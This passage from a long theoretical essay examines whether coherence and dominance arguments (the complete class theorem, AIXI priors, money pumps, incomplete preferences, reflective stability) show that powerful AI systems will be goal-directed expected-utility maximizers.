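Since every policy is undominated here, premise 2 of the forecast implies that every policy is Bayes. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Bayes when the agent has a finite lifetime, using ordinary countably additive priors that give every computable environment positive probability.

Leike and Hutter start with any universal prior, any computable policy, such as "always press left", and a small number ε, such as 0.01. They then define an environment in which, as long as the agent presses left, observations and rewards have exactly the probabilities that the original prior implies. After the agent first presses right, the reward is 0 forever. The new prior, which they call the *dogmatic prior*, gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, and spreads the remaining 1% over all environments in their original proportions.

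Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.1 per step from pressing left. Pressing right would yield no reward in the special environment and at most 1 per step in any other. The expected value of pressing right is therefore at most 0.0099, so the agent presses left.

Whatever the agent sees after pressing left is equally probable in the special environment and under the original prior, so Bayes's theorem leaves the weights at 99% and 1%. The right button may give a reward of 0.9 at every step, but the agent won't find out unless it presses that button, and it will do so only if its expected reward from pressing left falls to about 1% of the maximum.

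With a finite lifetime, even that exception disappears. The agent could live through only finitely many histories, and at each one the policy has positive expected reward over the remaining steps under the original prior. If ε is smaller than the smallest of these expected rewards, the agent never abandons the policy. So for any policy without lotteries, there is a universal prior under which each action along the policy's own history is the only best one. With an infinite lifetime, the match is slightly looser. For any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior produces an agent whose expected reward is within that margin of the policy's in every environment.

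A different construction, the *indifference prior*, makes every policy optimal at once, including those that use lotteries. In the two-button case, it works as though a fair coin toss before each step decided whether to swap the buttons. The agent's choices then make no difference to what it expects throughout its lifetime.

These agents can learn in the usual sense, since a Bayesian of this kind comes to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly. The dogmatic agent goes wrong because it avoids the data that would correct it, whereas the Bayesians in David Freedman's examples went wrong even though their data contained the answer. If someone else pressed the right button once and a reward appeared, the dogmatic agent would immediately rule out the special environment.

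Leike and Hutter also give an example in which the agent must predict the next bit in a sequence. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. This can't happen if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the threat of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

Premises 1 and 2 are therefore both true in this setting, but neither helps us predict what an AI will do. No policy is dominated, and every policy is Bayes for an AI with a finite lifetime. Premise 3 says that an AI with a Bayes policy is a goal-directed maximizer, so it would imply that every such AI is one, including an AI that always presses the left button or never acts. Premise 3 is therefore false unless we restrict the prior or the set of environments.

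### Can we exclude the bad priors?

Leike and Hutter say that both of these priors should count as unnatural. Finding a principle that excludes them is harder. One proposal is to require that the programming language behind a prior be close to some ordinary language, meaning that a short program translates each into the other.

By their estimates, the proposal is effective against the indifference prior, because translation in one direction takes about as many bits as there are steps in the agent's lifetime, or a million bits for a million steps. It is less effective against the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.01, translation takes 7 bits in one direction and little more than a description of the favoured policy in the other. The proposal therefore rules out dogmas about complicated policies but not about simple ones such as "always press left". It also assumes that we have already chosen an ordinary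 language for comparison.

The choice of prior also affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the test. Suppose the test gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which pressing the left button first leads to a reward of 1 forever and pressing the right button first leads to 0 forever. Every policy that starts with the left button scores above 0.999, and every policy that starts with the right scores below 0.001. Swapping the buttons reverses the ranking. Leike and Hutter prove that "do nothing" comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some universal prior, and that AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score close to the minimum. Since each universal prior has its own AIXI,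 universal AI is a less definite endpoint than its name suggests.

We can predict more if we restrict the set of environments. Hutter (2002) showed that if some policy eventually earns the best possible average reward in every environment in a set, then so does a Bayesian policy whose prior gives each of those environments positive weight. Such a policy exists when the agent can fully observe its situation and can always get from any situation to any other. In these environments, we can therefore predict that a Bayesian agent with such a prior will perform well on average in the long run, whatever the other details of its prior. The result doesn't extend to all computable environments, because a wrong first action can be irreversible and no policy chooses the right first action in every environment. Real agents also face some irreversible choices.

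Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a case in which AIXI never comes to act optimally, and says that a good exploration method such as Thompson sampling eases the problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The dogmatic agent would pick something other than the special environment about 1% of the time, so sooner or later it would press the right button. (The same paper still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties, although it is one that every policy has.)

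Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a long-run guarantee must explore by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that explores this way also no longer maximizes expected reward under its own prior. If developers build capable AI along these lines, it will not be a Bayesian maximizer in the forecast's sense, and dominance gives them no reason to avoid building it.

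### Utilities over whole histories

With the dogmatic prior, we can fit a Bayesian to any policy by adjusting its beliefs. We can also do this by adjusting its utilities, whatever its beliefs are. Rohin Shah made this the main point of *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), a widely discussed criticism of the forecast.

Shah's construction gives an agent credit whenever it does what its policy prescribes. For example, let it earn half a point if its first action matches the policy, a quarter of a point if its second does, an eighth for the third, and so on. An agent that follows the policy is certain to earn the full point in every environment, and an agent that departs from it earns less. The policy therefore maximizes expected utility under every prior. (If the environment might end early, the credit should also stop at the first departure, so that the agent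 can't gain by departing in order to last longer.)

Every policy was undominated when reward was fixed in advance, but under this utility function the chosen policy dominates every policy that ever acts differently. Dominance can therefore rule out no policies or almost all of them, depending on the utility function we supply.

The current theory of universal agents allows such utilities. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function over whole histories. Continuity means, roughly, that what happens very late makes very little difference. Compactness then guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Shah's utility function, in which credit halves at every step, is continuous in this sense.

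Shah's example of an agent without goals is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes the expected value of some utility function, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything and won't gather resources to protect its twitching. Shah agreed that nobody would want to build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, which the theorems don't cover.

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) considers whether we can avoid the problem by requiring utilities to depend on the state of the world at a moment rather than on its whole history. In his example, a traveller goes round three cities in a circle, like the driver in Steve Omohundro's argument, and pays $50 for each leg. The traveller has wasted $150 if utilities depend only on the current city, but might simply like round trips if utilities can depend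 on whole histories.

Ngo found two difficulties with the restriction. It excludes ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read in every one of the next thousand years, because no snapshot of the world at a single moment shows whether the author has succeeded. It also fails to show that the traveller is inconsistent, because he comes back older and with new memories, and so is not in quite the same state as before. We can call the trip inconsistent only if we decide that these differences don't count. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

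### Simplicity, training and shared resources

Nobody expects a real AI to have a utility function that rewards whatever it does. The best replies to Shah and to Leike and Hutter therefore use facts about real agents to narrow down those agents' priors and utilities.

One such fact is that real agents are finite. Consider the two-button agent again, with a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. Over 20 steps, a policy without lotteries must specify an action for 1,048,575 possible situations, so a typical policy takes about a million bits to write down. Over 300 steps it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any policy a machine can carry out over a long period must have a much shorter description. This excludes nearly all policies, but it doesn't favour policies that pursue goals, because "always press left" has about as short a description as a policy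 can have.

Training is more selective. Developers who train an AI by reinforcement score some results higher than others, and an agent that goes round in circles usually gets worse results. They also train it in particular environments, none of which is likely to be a buddy environment for a useless policy. Training therefore tends to produce agents that are good at getting high-scoring results. The scores, not Wald's theorem, give us a strong reason to expect some goal-directed behaviour from such systems. That reason is weaker for situations unlike those in training, where policies with equal training scores may act quite differently.

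Dominance is somewhat more useful for predicting behavior when an agent spends one limited resource on many tasks, as the hospital administrator does in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay. If he cares only about money and lives, an observer can identify purchases that save fewer lives than the same money could have saved elsewhere, but those purchases may be fine if he also cares about which patients he saves. The argument works to the extent that we know what the agent does not care about, which we can often guess well when the resource is money, energy or computing time.

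AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues, in a related reply, that an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function can still be inconsistent by the standard of its own preferences, and so be under pressure to change.

### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to show mathematically what we gain by fixing what an agent cares about. Their 2024 post *a simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that moves through a finite number of steps. Its current state and action determine its next state, and its action can depend only on the time and the current state. The agent cares only about which state it ends in. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where the agent values every final state equally.

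Take Omohundro's driver again, moving among San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley. Suppose it takes at most a day to get from any of these cities to any other, and the driver cares only about where the week ends. Always staying put is then inconsistent, unless the driver doesn't care which city that is. A driver who starts in San Francisco and stays there could have ended the week in Berkeley, so San Francisco must be at least as good as Berkeley. A driver who starts in Berkeley and stays there could have ended it in San Francisco, so Berkeley must be at least as good as San Francisco. The same holds for every pair of cities. Always driving on to the next city in a circle fails for the same reason.

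The general proof works backwards from the final states. The value of a state on a given day is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If an optimal policy picks A over B in one state and B over A in another, then A and B must have the same value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some unequal values.

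This constraint is real, and it applies even without a bookmaker or trading partner. Wentworth and Lorell add that it extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. But we can count how many policies it excludes. In the three-city example, only the last day's plan matters, because every city is still within reach until then. That plan assigns a destination to each of the three cities, so there are 27 possible plans. A policy fails only if the three destinations are all different, which is true of 6 of the 27 plans. So 78% of all policies are optimal for some unequal values, and with ten cities the share rises to more than 99.9%.

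A driver who goes in circles for six days and heads for Berkeley on the seventh passes. The theorem would rule out more behavior if the cities were several days apart, because a driver who wanted to end in Berkeley would have to set out in time. Wentworth and Lorell stress this point and expect coherence to matter mainly for agents whose choices serve distant goals. The theorem would also rule out more if the final state included the fuel left in the tank and we knew that the driver wanted fuel. But we can't get that preference from the theorem, and burning fuel all week is optimal for a driver who wants an empty tank.

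Two small changes to the setting remove the constraint altogether. The first, which Wentworth and Lorell mention, is to let the agent also value what happens along the way. Every policy is then optimal for some values that are not all equal. The second is to include a record of the week's route in the final state, for example by giving the driver a diary. No two routes then lead to the same final state, and the driver never faces the same choice from two different places, so no inconsistency can arise and every policy passes. This makes Ngo's point about memories precise, and most AI systems that act over long periods keep records.

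The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof breaks down completely if the agent is unsure of its current state, and that they would like to derive a probability distribution along with the values. The forecast assumes an agent with both a prior and values, but Wald's theorem derives only the prior, taking the loss as given, and theirs derives only the values, for an agent that needs no prior.

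A commenter on *a simple toy coherence theorem* objected that the theorem begs most of the question by assuming that the agent has utilities over outcomes. That seems right if the aim is to prove that capable agents have goals. The theorem is more useful to someone who already has evidence, perhaps from an AI's training, that the AI cares about certain outcomes and not about how it reaches them.

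## What does the theorem assume about the agent?

The proof of the finite theorem represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks. This step assumes the agent's losses are numbers, so it can rank any two outcomes. The proof also assumes that the agent can mix any two rules, that a single loss covers everything it cares about, and that it chooses a complete plan before any data arrive. Many agents don't meet these assumptions, and for some of them an undominated rule need not be Bayes even in a small finite problem.

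### Outcomes the agent cannot rank

An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Lederman (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. An agent with incomplete preferences has a *preferential gap*, a pair of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar.

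Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems cited in support of coherence arguments shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices. Several of them, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't mention dominance. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking. Without completeness, the agent has no numerical utility function, so its decision rules can't be represented as points, and the proof can't derive a prior from a plane separating those points from better ones.

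Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between B and each of the other two. It owns A, and somebody offers to swap A for B and then B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it accepts both it ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent keeps B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it doesn't prefer A⁻ to B. He proves that an agent can always follow the policy without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last choice to the first. Suppose it passes up X for a later choice between Y and Z, and the policy then forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing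 Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that reasoned backwards would have kept X.

Chance makes this policy less effective. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B if a coin lands heads, and between A⁻ and B if it lands tails. For illustration, give each option a score for money and a score for sentiment: A is (10, 0), A⁻ is (9, 0) and B is (0, 10). Before the toss, the agent's four possible plans have these expected scores:

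| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Money | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A⁻ | 9.5 | 0 |
| A | B | 5 | 5 |
| B | A⁻ | 4.5 | 5 |
| B | B | 0 | 10 |

The third plan obeys Thornley's policy, since the agent isn't offered A on tails. But the second plan gives the agent the album just as often, and otherwise gives it the egg with the dollar instead of the egg alone. Neither choice in the third plan is a mistake on its own, and only an agent that compares whole plans will see that the second is better.

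The complete class theorem can apply to an agent that does compare whole plans, at least when the gaps in its preferences come from a finite list of concerns, each with its own numerical scale. If the concerns replace the states, each plan is a point with one coordinate for each concern, and every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of those coordinates. The second plan maximizes such a sum if money has a weight between 0.5 and about 0.526. In *Complete Class*, Demski similarly replaces states with people and describes the theorem as being about compromise between different preference relations.

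An agent with gaps of this kind can look like a maximizer within any one problem, but the weights on its concerns may differ in the next problem if it didn't plan for both together. When the state is also unknown, the theorem gives a weight to each pair of state and concern, so money may count for more in one state than in another. Thornley is right that the usual theorem doesn't apply to this agent. The version that does apply is too weak to support the forecast because it doesn't supply one utility function for all occasions.

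### Replies to Thornley, and money pumps

In the discussion of Thornley's argument, Yudkowsky replied that a trader could fill every gap in the agent's preferences by swapping the two goods in whichever direction completes a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. But Thornley's policy gives the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is neither Bayesian nor dominated, and compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which can't lose anything because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

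Another commenter thought that an agent with one gap hardly differed from a maximizer. Thornley agreed, but said that agents with many gaps might behave quite differently. Gaps do affect behaviour. An agent that chooses B over A on one occasion and A⁻ over B on another can't be maximizing a utility function that ranks A above A⁻. This answers an objection from others that gaps inside the agent's head don't matter because decision theory is about behaviour.

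The commenters had more success with transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar for B and another for A, then accepts a dollar to take C back, and ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley accepted this argument, but it doesn't work if the agent has a gap rather than indifference between A and C. A commenter then proposed a case in which the agent first chooses between A and C. If it picks C, it can pay a penny to get B and another to get A. An agent that foresees these trades takes A immediately, and would even pay a penny to do so, which amounts to paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, although it is not dominated. He also said he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced AI systems will know their future trades. His proof that the policy never conflicts with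 the agent's preferences depends on that assumption.

Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He gives money pumps for completeness, transitivity and *independence*, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference. For *continuity*, which excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others, he finds only "almost" a money pump. His arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist all of them. His argument for completeness relies on the principle that an agent should avoid situations where it could make itself worse off but not better off. This principle is hard to accept if the agent can enter the situation and simply choose well.

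*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) answers the objection that agents with circular preferences can protect themselves from money pumps by looking ahead, showing that they can't always do so. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that A⁻ is slightly worse than A but better than B. The agent can take A⁻ now or continue. If it continues, it can take B or continue again, to a last choice between A and C. Looking ahead, it sees that it would take C at the last choice, and would therefore take B over C at the second. The first choice is then between A⁻ and B, so it takes A⁻, although it could have had A by continuing twice. Because the agent stops at the first choice, the argument doesn't require it to trust its own rationality after an irrational choice.

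This agent looks ahead but chooses one step at a time. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent can instead consider the whole decision tree and plan to avoid the bad outcomes. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, a 2022 post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, objects that these arguments also need the same outcome to appear at several places in a tree. If an agent cares about how it got something, getting A at the end is a different outcome from getting the A it turned down at the start. The post suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, then adopting the simplest general rule that passes, but it leaves many of the details open.

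Peter Hammond proved a theorem in 1988 that derives completeness instead of assuming it (summarized in Grilo 2026, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*). The theorem assumes that the agent's decision rule covers every finite decision tree and always names at least one acceptable option. It also assumes that only the achievable consequences matter, not the shape of the tree, and that what is acceptable at a point in the tree doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Any such rule fits a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If the rule also satisfies continuity, and its choices stay the same when the state makes no difference to what the agent receives, it fits Bayesian expected utility, provided every state offers the same possible consequences and the agent ranks at least three of them differently.

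Thornley's policy violates the second property, because whether the agent will trade B for A⁻ depends on whether it has turned down A. His objection is therefore compatible with Hammond's theorem. A comment on Grilo's summary adds that the theorem shows only how we can represent an agent's behaviour, not that an agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates.

Demski sketches a way to weaken the assumptions. He replaces the numerical loss with a ranking of the actions within each possible world, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem turns each ranking into numbers. He then makes coin tosses part of the world, so that each world splits according to how the coins land. He argues that a dominating plan is then available whenever an agent violates independence. A theorem by Marcus Pivato lets him drop continuity too, but only by allowing infinite utilities. Finally, the coin tosses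 replace the probabilities in the lotteries. This approach would remove several assumptions, although a reader asked Demski to explain the step about independence and there is no answer on the page. The approach would not meet Thornley's objection, because the ranking within each world is still complete.

### Agents that cannot mix rules

An agent that can't randomize can be undominated among its options without being Bayes for any prior, as in the first example, where the agent took the safe option among three. Faulty hardware can have the same effect. Suppose an agent in the urn problem can run only three programs. One always answers "urn 1", one always answers "urn 2", and one answers "urn 1" unless the ball is green. Their risks in the two states are (0, 6), (10, 0) and (7, 4.8). The third program uses the evidence backwards, but neither of the others dominates it, because each has a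 higher risk in one state. It still isn't Bayes, because under every prior at least one of the constant answers has a lower average risk. Choosing between the constant answers with a fair coin would have risks of (5, 3) and dominate the third program.

This exception is often easy to remove. A deterministic agent can randomize by using an irrelevant detail of its observations, such as the last digit of a clock. Repetition also helps. If the agent faces the three-option choice twice in the same world and adds up its payoffs, it can choose each risky option once and get 11 in either world, compared with 4 from choosing the safe option twice.

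Limited memory is a harder problem. A program that mixes two others has to contain both, so an agent whose best programs each fill its memory can't mix them, and its set of possible policies isn't convex. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out that a constraint on rules changes which part of the frontier the agent can reach. The best rule within the constraint may be dominated by rules outside it. If the permitted rules still form a convex set, the finite theorem applies within that set, and a rule that no other permitted rule dominates has the lowest average risk of any permitted rule under some prior. But an observer who doesn't know about the constraint may infer the wrong prior or conclude that there isn't one.

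### Paying for information

Even an agent that can run any program may find that some aren't worth the resources they use. The loss can include those resources. Suppose an agent's basic camera can tell only whether the ball is blue, and each use of a better camera adds 1.5 to the loss. Answering "urn 1" unless the ball is blue has risks of (2, 3.6). In the original table, this rule is dominated by the rule that answers "urn 1" on blue and green, which has risks of (1, 3.6). But the second rule needs the better camera, which raises its risks to (2.5, 5.1). When the loss includes camera use, the first rule is undominated and Bayes, although an observer who overlooked camera use would think that the agent was incurring avoidable loss.

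Wald's theorem still holds if the agent can mix its programs and the loss of a mixture is the average of the programs' losses. But a Bayes rule may not then make the best use of the available evidence, so the theorem constrains the agent's observable behavior less.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, compare decision rules by how much information they use as well as by expected utility. Their agent receives a signal and issues a report. One rule dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high, it uses no more information, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. The information a rule uses is the *mutual information* between signal and report, which measures how much the reports vary with the signals. They derive this measure from requirements on scoring forecasts, including one that a forecast made in two stages should get the same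 total score as one made in a single stage.

They find that the undominated rules are those of the form

probability of report y after signal s ∝ q(y) · exp(λU(s, y)),

together with some mixtures of such rules. Here q(y) is how often the agent gives report y overall, U is the utility, and λ is larger when information is cheaper. If two signals are equally likely and a correct report is worth 1, an agent with λ = 2 is right about 88% of the time. It uses about 0.47 bits of information per report, when it would need a full bit to be right every time.

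Like Wald's, the proof uses a line that touches a frontier, but the slope of this line is the rate at which the agent trades expected utility for information, not a prior. The expected utility already uses a fixed probability for each signal, so the theorem describes how an agent that has probabilities should economize on information. It gives no reason to think that a limited agent will have probabilities.

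### One loss and one standard

A rule can be dominated under one loss and undominated under another. For example, the forecaster's rule of announcing the observed frequency of heads is dominated under log loss but not under squared error. Dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), where θ is the bias of the coin, doesn't change which rules are dominated, as before. Under this rescaled loss, the observed frequency is the only Bayes rule for a uniform prior, so no other rule dominates it.

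In their 2026 paper, Polson and Zantedeschi use this forecaster to show that consistency does not guarantee admissibility. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it forecasts 70%. By its own probabilities, its next forecast will be 8/11 with probability 0.7 and 7/11 with probability 0.3, which also averages 70%. So it never expects its forecast to move in a particular direction, and it finds nothing to correct when it checks its forecasts against its own probabilities. Yet under log loss it is dominated by the rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts. In a simulation of a coin with a 30% chance of heads, with forecasts kept at least a millionth away from 0 and 1, the frequency rule has an average loss of 1.286 after 5 tosses, compared with 0.694 for the other rule. After 50 tosses, both have an average loss of 0.621.

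They also compare four standards that different parts of a prediction system might have to meet:

- *Admissibility* is the usual standard for a predictor, that no other rule dominates it.
- *Anytime validity* is for a running test of a hypothesis. The test has to limit false alarms no matter when the user stops, and no other such test may accumulate evidence faster.
- *Coverage* is for ranges of predictions. The ranges have to contain the truth at a stated rate, such as 90%, and be as short as possible within a declared family.
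- *Long-run performance* is for a sequence of forecasts. Their average loss has to approach the lowest possible for the true state.

In one simulation, a conventional test that the user checked five times rejected a true hypothesis 16.5% of the time, although each check had a false alarm rate of about 5%. The anytime-valid test rejected it 3.1% of the time.

Polson and Zantedeschi prove that meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another. For every ordered pair of standards, they construct a system that meets the first and fails the second. They acknowledge that this may look true by definition, because the standards apply to different kinds of object. Most of their examples do little to change that impression, since they combine a good component of one kind with a bad component of another. A more informative example is a forecaster who is certain that a coin has a 30% chance of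 heads and always announces 30%. This forecaster is undominated, but if the true chance is 70%, its average loss stays at 0.95 per toss, while the lowest possible average is 0.61. The standards are compatible, however, and a Bayesian with a well-spread prior can be both undominated and good in the long run.

Premise 1 of the AI forecast therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the standard. If developers select a system for reliable coverage, it may follow a policy that is dominated in expected loss, and the selection process would not correct this.

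In finite problems, reasoning from the worst case doesn't let an agent avoid having a prior. A minimax rule that is also admissible lies on the lower edge of the risk set, so it is Bayes for some prior. In the urn problem, the minimax rule has a risk of 24/11 in both states and is Bayes for a probability of 6/11 that the ball came from urn 1.

That probability changes with the stakes, though, even when the agent learns nothing new about the urns. Suppose we double the loss for naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1, from 10 to 20. Under the minimax rule, the agent now answers "urn 1" whenever the ball is green and with probability 3/4 when it is blue. The rule's risk is 3 in both states, and it is Bayes only if urn 1 has a prior probability of 3/8. An observer who inferred the first prior and used it to predict the agent's behaviour in the second problem would be wrong.

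### Plans made in advance

Wald's theorem is about plans that the agent chooses before it sees any data. This hardly matters for an agent with an ordinary prior, but it can matter a great deal for other agents, such as those with finitely additive priors.

Suppose, for example, that the minimax agent waits until it has seen the ball and then considers the worst case. It has no prior for the colour to revise, so it considers only the two possible urns and the losses of 10 and 6, and answers "urn 1" with probability 5/8 whatever the colour. Its risk is 3.75 in both states, compared with about 2.18 for the plan it would have made in advance. Minimax therefore gives a dominated rule when the agent applies it after seeing the ball, although it gives an undominated one when the agent applies it to whole plans.

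Choosing well at every step isn't enough either. Polson and Zantedeschi note that an agent can be admissible at every sample size while being Bayes for a different prior each time. Suppose a forecaster predicts coin tosses, starting at 50% for heads. After one toss, it adds half a head and half a tail to the count and forecasts the resulting share of heads. After two tosses, it adds one of each instead. Its forecast is then 75% after one head and still 75% after two. Each forecast on its own is undominated under log loss.

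The total over three tosses, however, is dominated. This forecaster in effect gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 3/32 but heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads 2/32 each, although the three sequences are equally likely whatever the bias of the coin. A rival that gives each of them the average, 7/96, and does the same for the three sequences with one head, has a lower expected total at every bias strictly between 0 and 1, because the logarithm penalizes uneven probabilities for equally likely sequences. The rival announces a 71% chance of heads after one head and 79% after two.

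The theorem therefore provides a single prior only for an agent whose whole policy is undominated when judged by its total loss. The agent doesn't have to represent or update that prior. It could follow a lookup table that somebody else wrote. If it doesn't reason as a Bayesian, it may have to stick to the table even when its own reasoning later favors something else, as Thornley's agent does when it refuses a trade because of its past. Gustafsson argues against relying on this kind of resolve.

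### Agents that would appoint themselves

An agent that never wanted its future self to choose differently would face no conflict between its plans and its later choices. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* turns a version of this idea into a theorem with two axioms.

The first assumption is *consequentialism*. A scenario is a numbered list of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each available action. The agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on this list.

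The second is *reflective stability*, which applies when the agent is a leader appointing a successor. The leader knows only the probability of each scenario that the successor may face. If some candidate would produce the same results as the leader would in every scenario, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

To see how the proof works, suppose an agent never randomizes and always picks the option whose chance of winning a prize is nearest to 50%. It takes a 40% chance over 80%, and a 60% chance over 20%. Now suppose it is choosing a successor that is equally likely to face either of these choices. A successor that follows the same rule would win with probability 50% overall, while one that takes 40% in the first case and 20% in the second would win with probability 30%. Reflective stability requires the agent to pick the successor with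 the 50% chance.

In a second set-up, the successor is equally likely to face the choice between a 40% and an 80% chance of winning or a situation in which every action gives a 20% chance. A successor like the leader wins with probability 30% overall, and one who takes the 80% option wins with probability 50%. Reflective stability requires the leader to pick 30% over 50%. But the leader sees the same two lotteries in both set-ups, and we can list them in the same order. By the first axiom it must choose the same way each time, so it can't be reflectively stable.

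In the general proof, a direction is free if the agent could have shifted its result that way in some scenario. In the example, the agent could have gone up from 40% and down from 60%. The two set-ups show that a direction and its opposite can't both be free for a reflectively stable agent. A similar construction shows that the free directions form a convex set. This set doesn't overlap with its mirror image, so a plane separates the two, and the tilt of the plane gives each outcome a utility. The agent always picks a lottery with the highest expected utility.

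If several lotteries tie, the same argument within the plane gives a second set of utilities to break the tie. Repeating this for any remaining ties gives at most one fewer set in total than there are outcomes. The result is similar to the sequence of weights that Che and colleagues found for Pareto optima. Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries this way is reflectively stable, because averaging over scenarios preserves the ranking.

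The theorem derives a complete ranking without assuming one, which makes it a better reply to Thornley than most. The agent discussed earlier takes B over A, A⁻ over B, and A over A⁻. If its successor is equally likely to face the first or the second choice, reflective stability requires the agent to prefer a lottery between B and A⁻ to a lottery between A and B. If the successor is equally likely to face the third choice or to receive B, the agent must have the opposite preference. These requirements contradict each other, so the agent can't satisfy both axioms. Thornley's agent avoids the contradiction by giving up the first axiom, since its choices depend on what it has turned down.

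The first axiom is less clearly a fair assumption for an AI with a memory. The theorem requires every outcome to be possible in every scenario, so one can't account for the memory by including the history in the outcomes. For example, "received A⁻ after turning down A" can't result from a scenario in which nobody offered A.

The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, which the proof needs for its separating plane, and that the agents can randomize. The post acknowledges that people rarely appoint successors, but suggests that choosing what to think may be similar to appointing one, because a thought affects how one will respond to later observations. It adds that people also use thoughts to compute and to make better predictions, which the model leaves out.

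The exceptions for unbounded unknowns, three or more means, and unknown functions cannot arise here. They all come from comparing risks state by state without agreed weights, but the lotteries already include the probabilities, so there are no separate states to compare. The exceptions apply again if a forecaster then relies on Wald's theorem to draw conclusions about the AI's beliefs.

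## Will powerful AI systems avoid dominated policies?

Premise 1 of the forecast is that a powerful AI will not follow a dominated policy. This is a prediction about how machines will behave, so no theorem can establish it. Its defenders point to pressures that should remove waste from any capable system. These pressures are real, but nobody knows how strong they are. In 2026, researchers could still find dominated forecasts in language models, although more accurate models tended to be more consistent.

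### Waste by the agent's own standards

Rohin Shah's twitching robot maximizes some utility function, so its behaviour alone can't prove that it is inconsistent. Katja Grace replied in a 2021 essay for AI Impacts that consistency depends on the preferences an agent actually has, and that an agent can waste things it values even if an observer could invent a utility function that its behaviour maximizes.

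Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant made these purchases because it wants the user to have good gym access and money, it would have done better by its own standards to stop after the first. An observer could instead suppose that the assistant likes this exact series of purchases.

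This argument treats preferences as more than a summary of behaviour. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees on where to go.

Grace expects an AI to come under this pressure in several ways. The AI may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, as Omohundro predicted. Its designers, or a training process that rewards success, may remove the waste. Less wasteful rivals may also displace it. Designers have a reason to step in even when the AI's preferences are consistent. Suppose it values red balls more on Tuesdays, and buys one for $15 on a Tuesday after its owner refused to pay $13. The AI has followed its preferences, but it and its owner together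 have wasted money.

She also guesses that an agent under this pressure will end up with preferences close to its original ones. If the number of blue balls it will trade for a red one wavers between 10 and 15, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start preferring some exact sequence of trades. It will then undermine its own goals less often and pursue them more effectively. If she is right, the pressure also supports premise 3, at least for agents that start with ordinary preferences.

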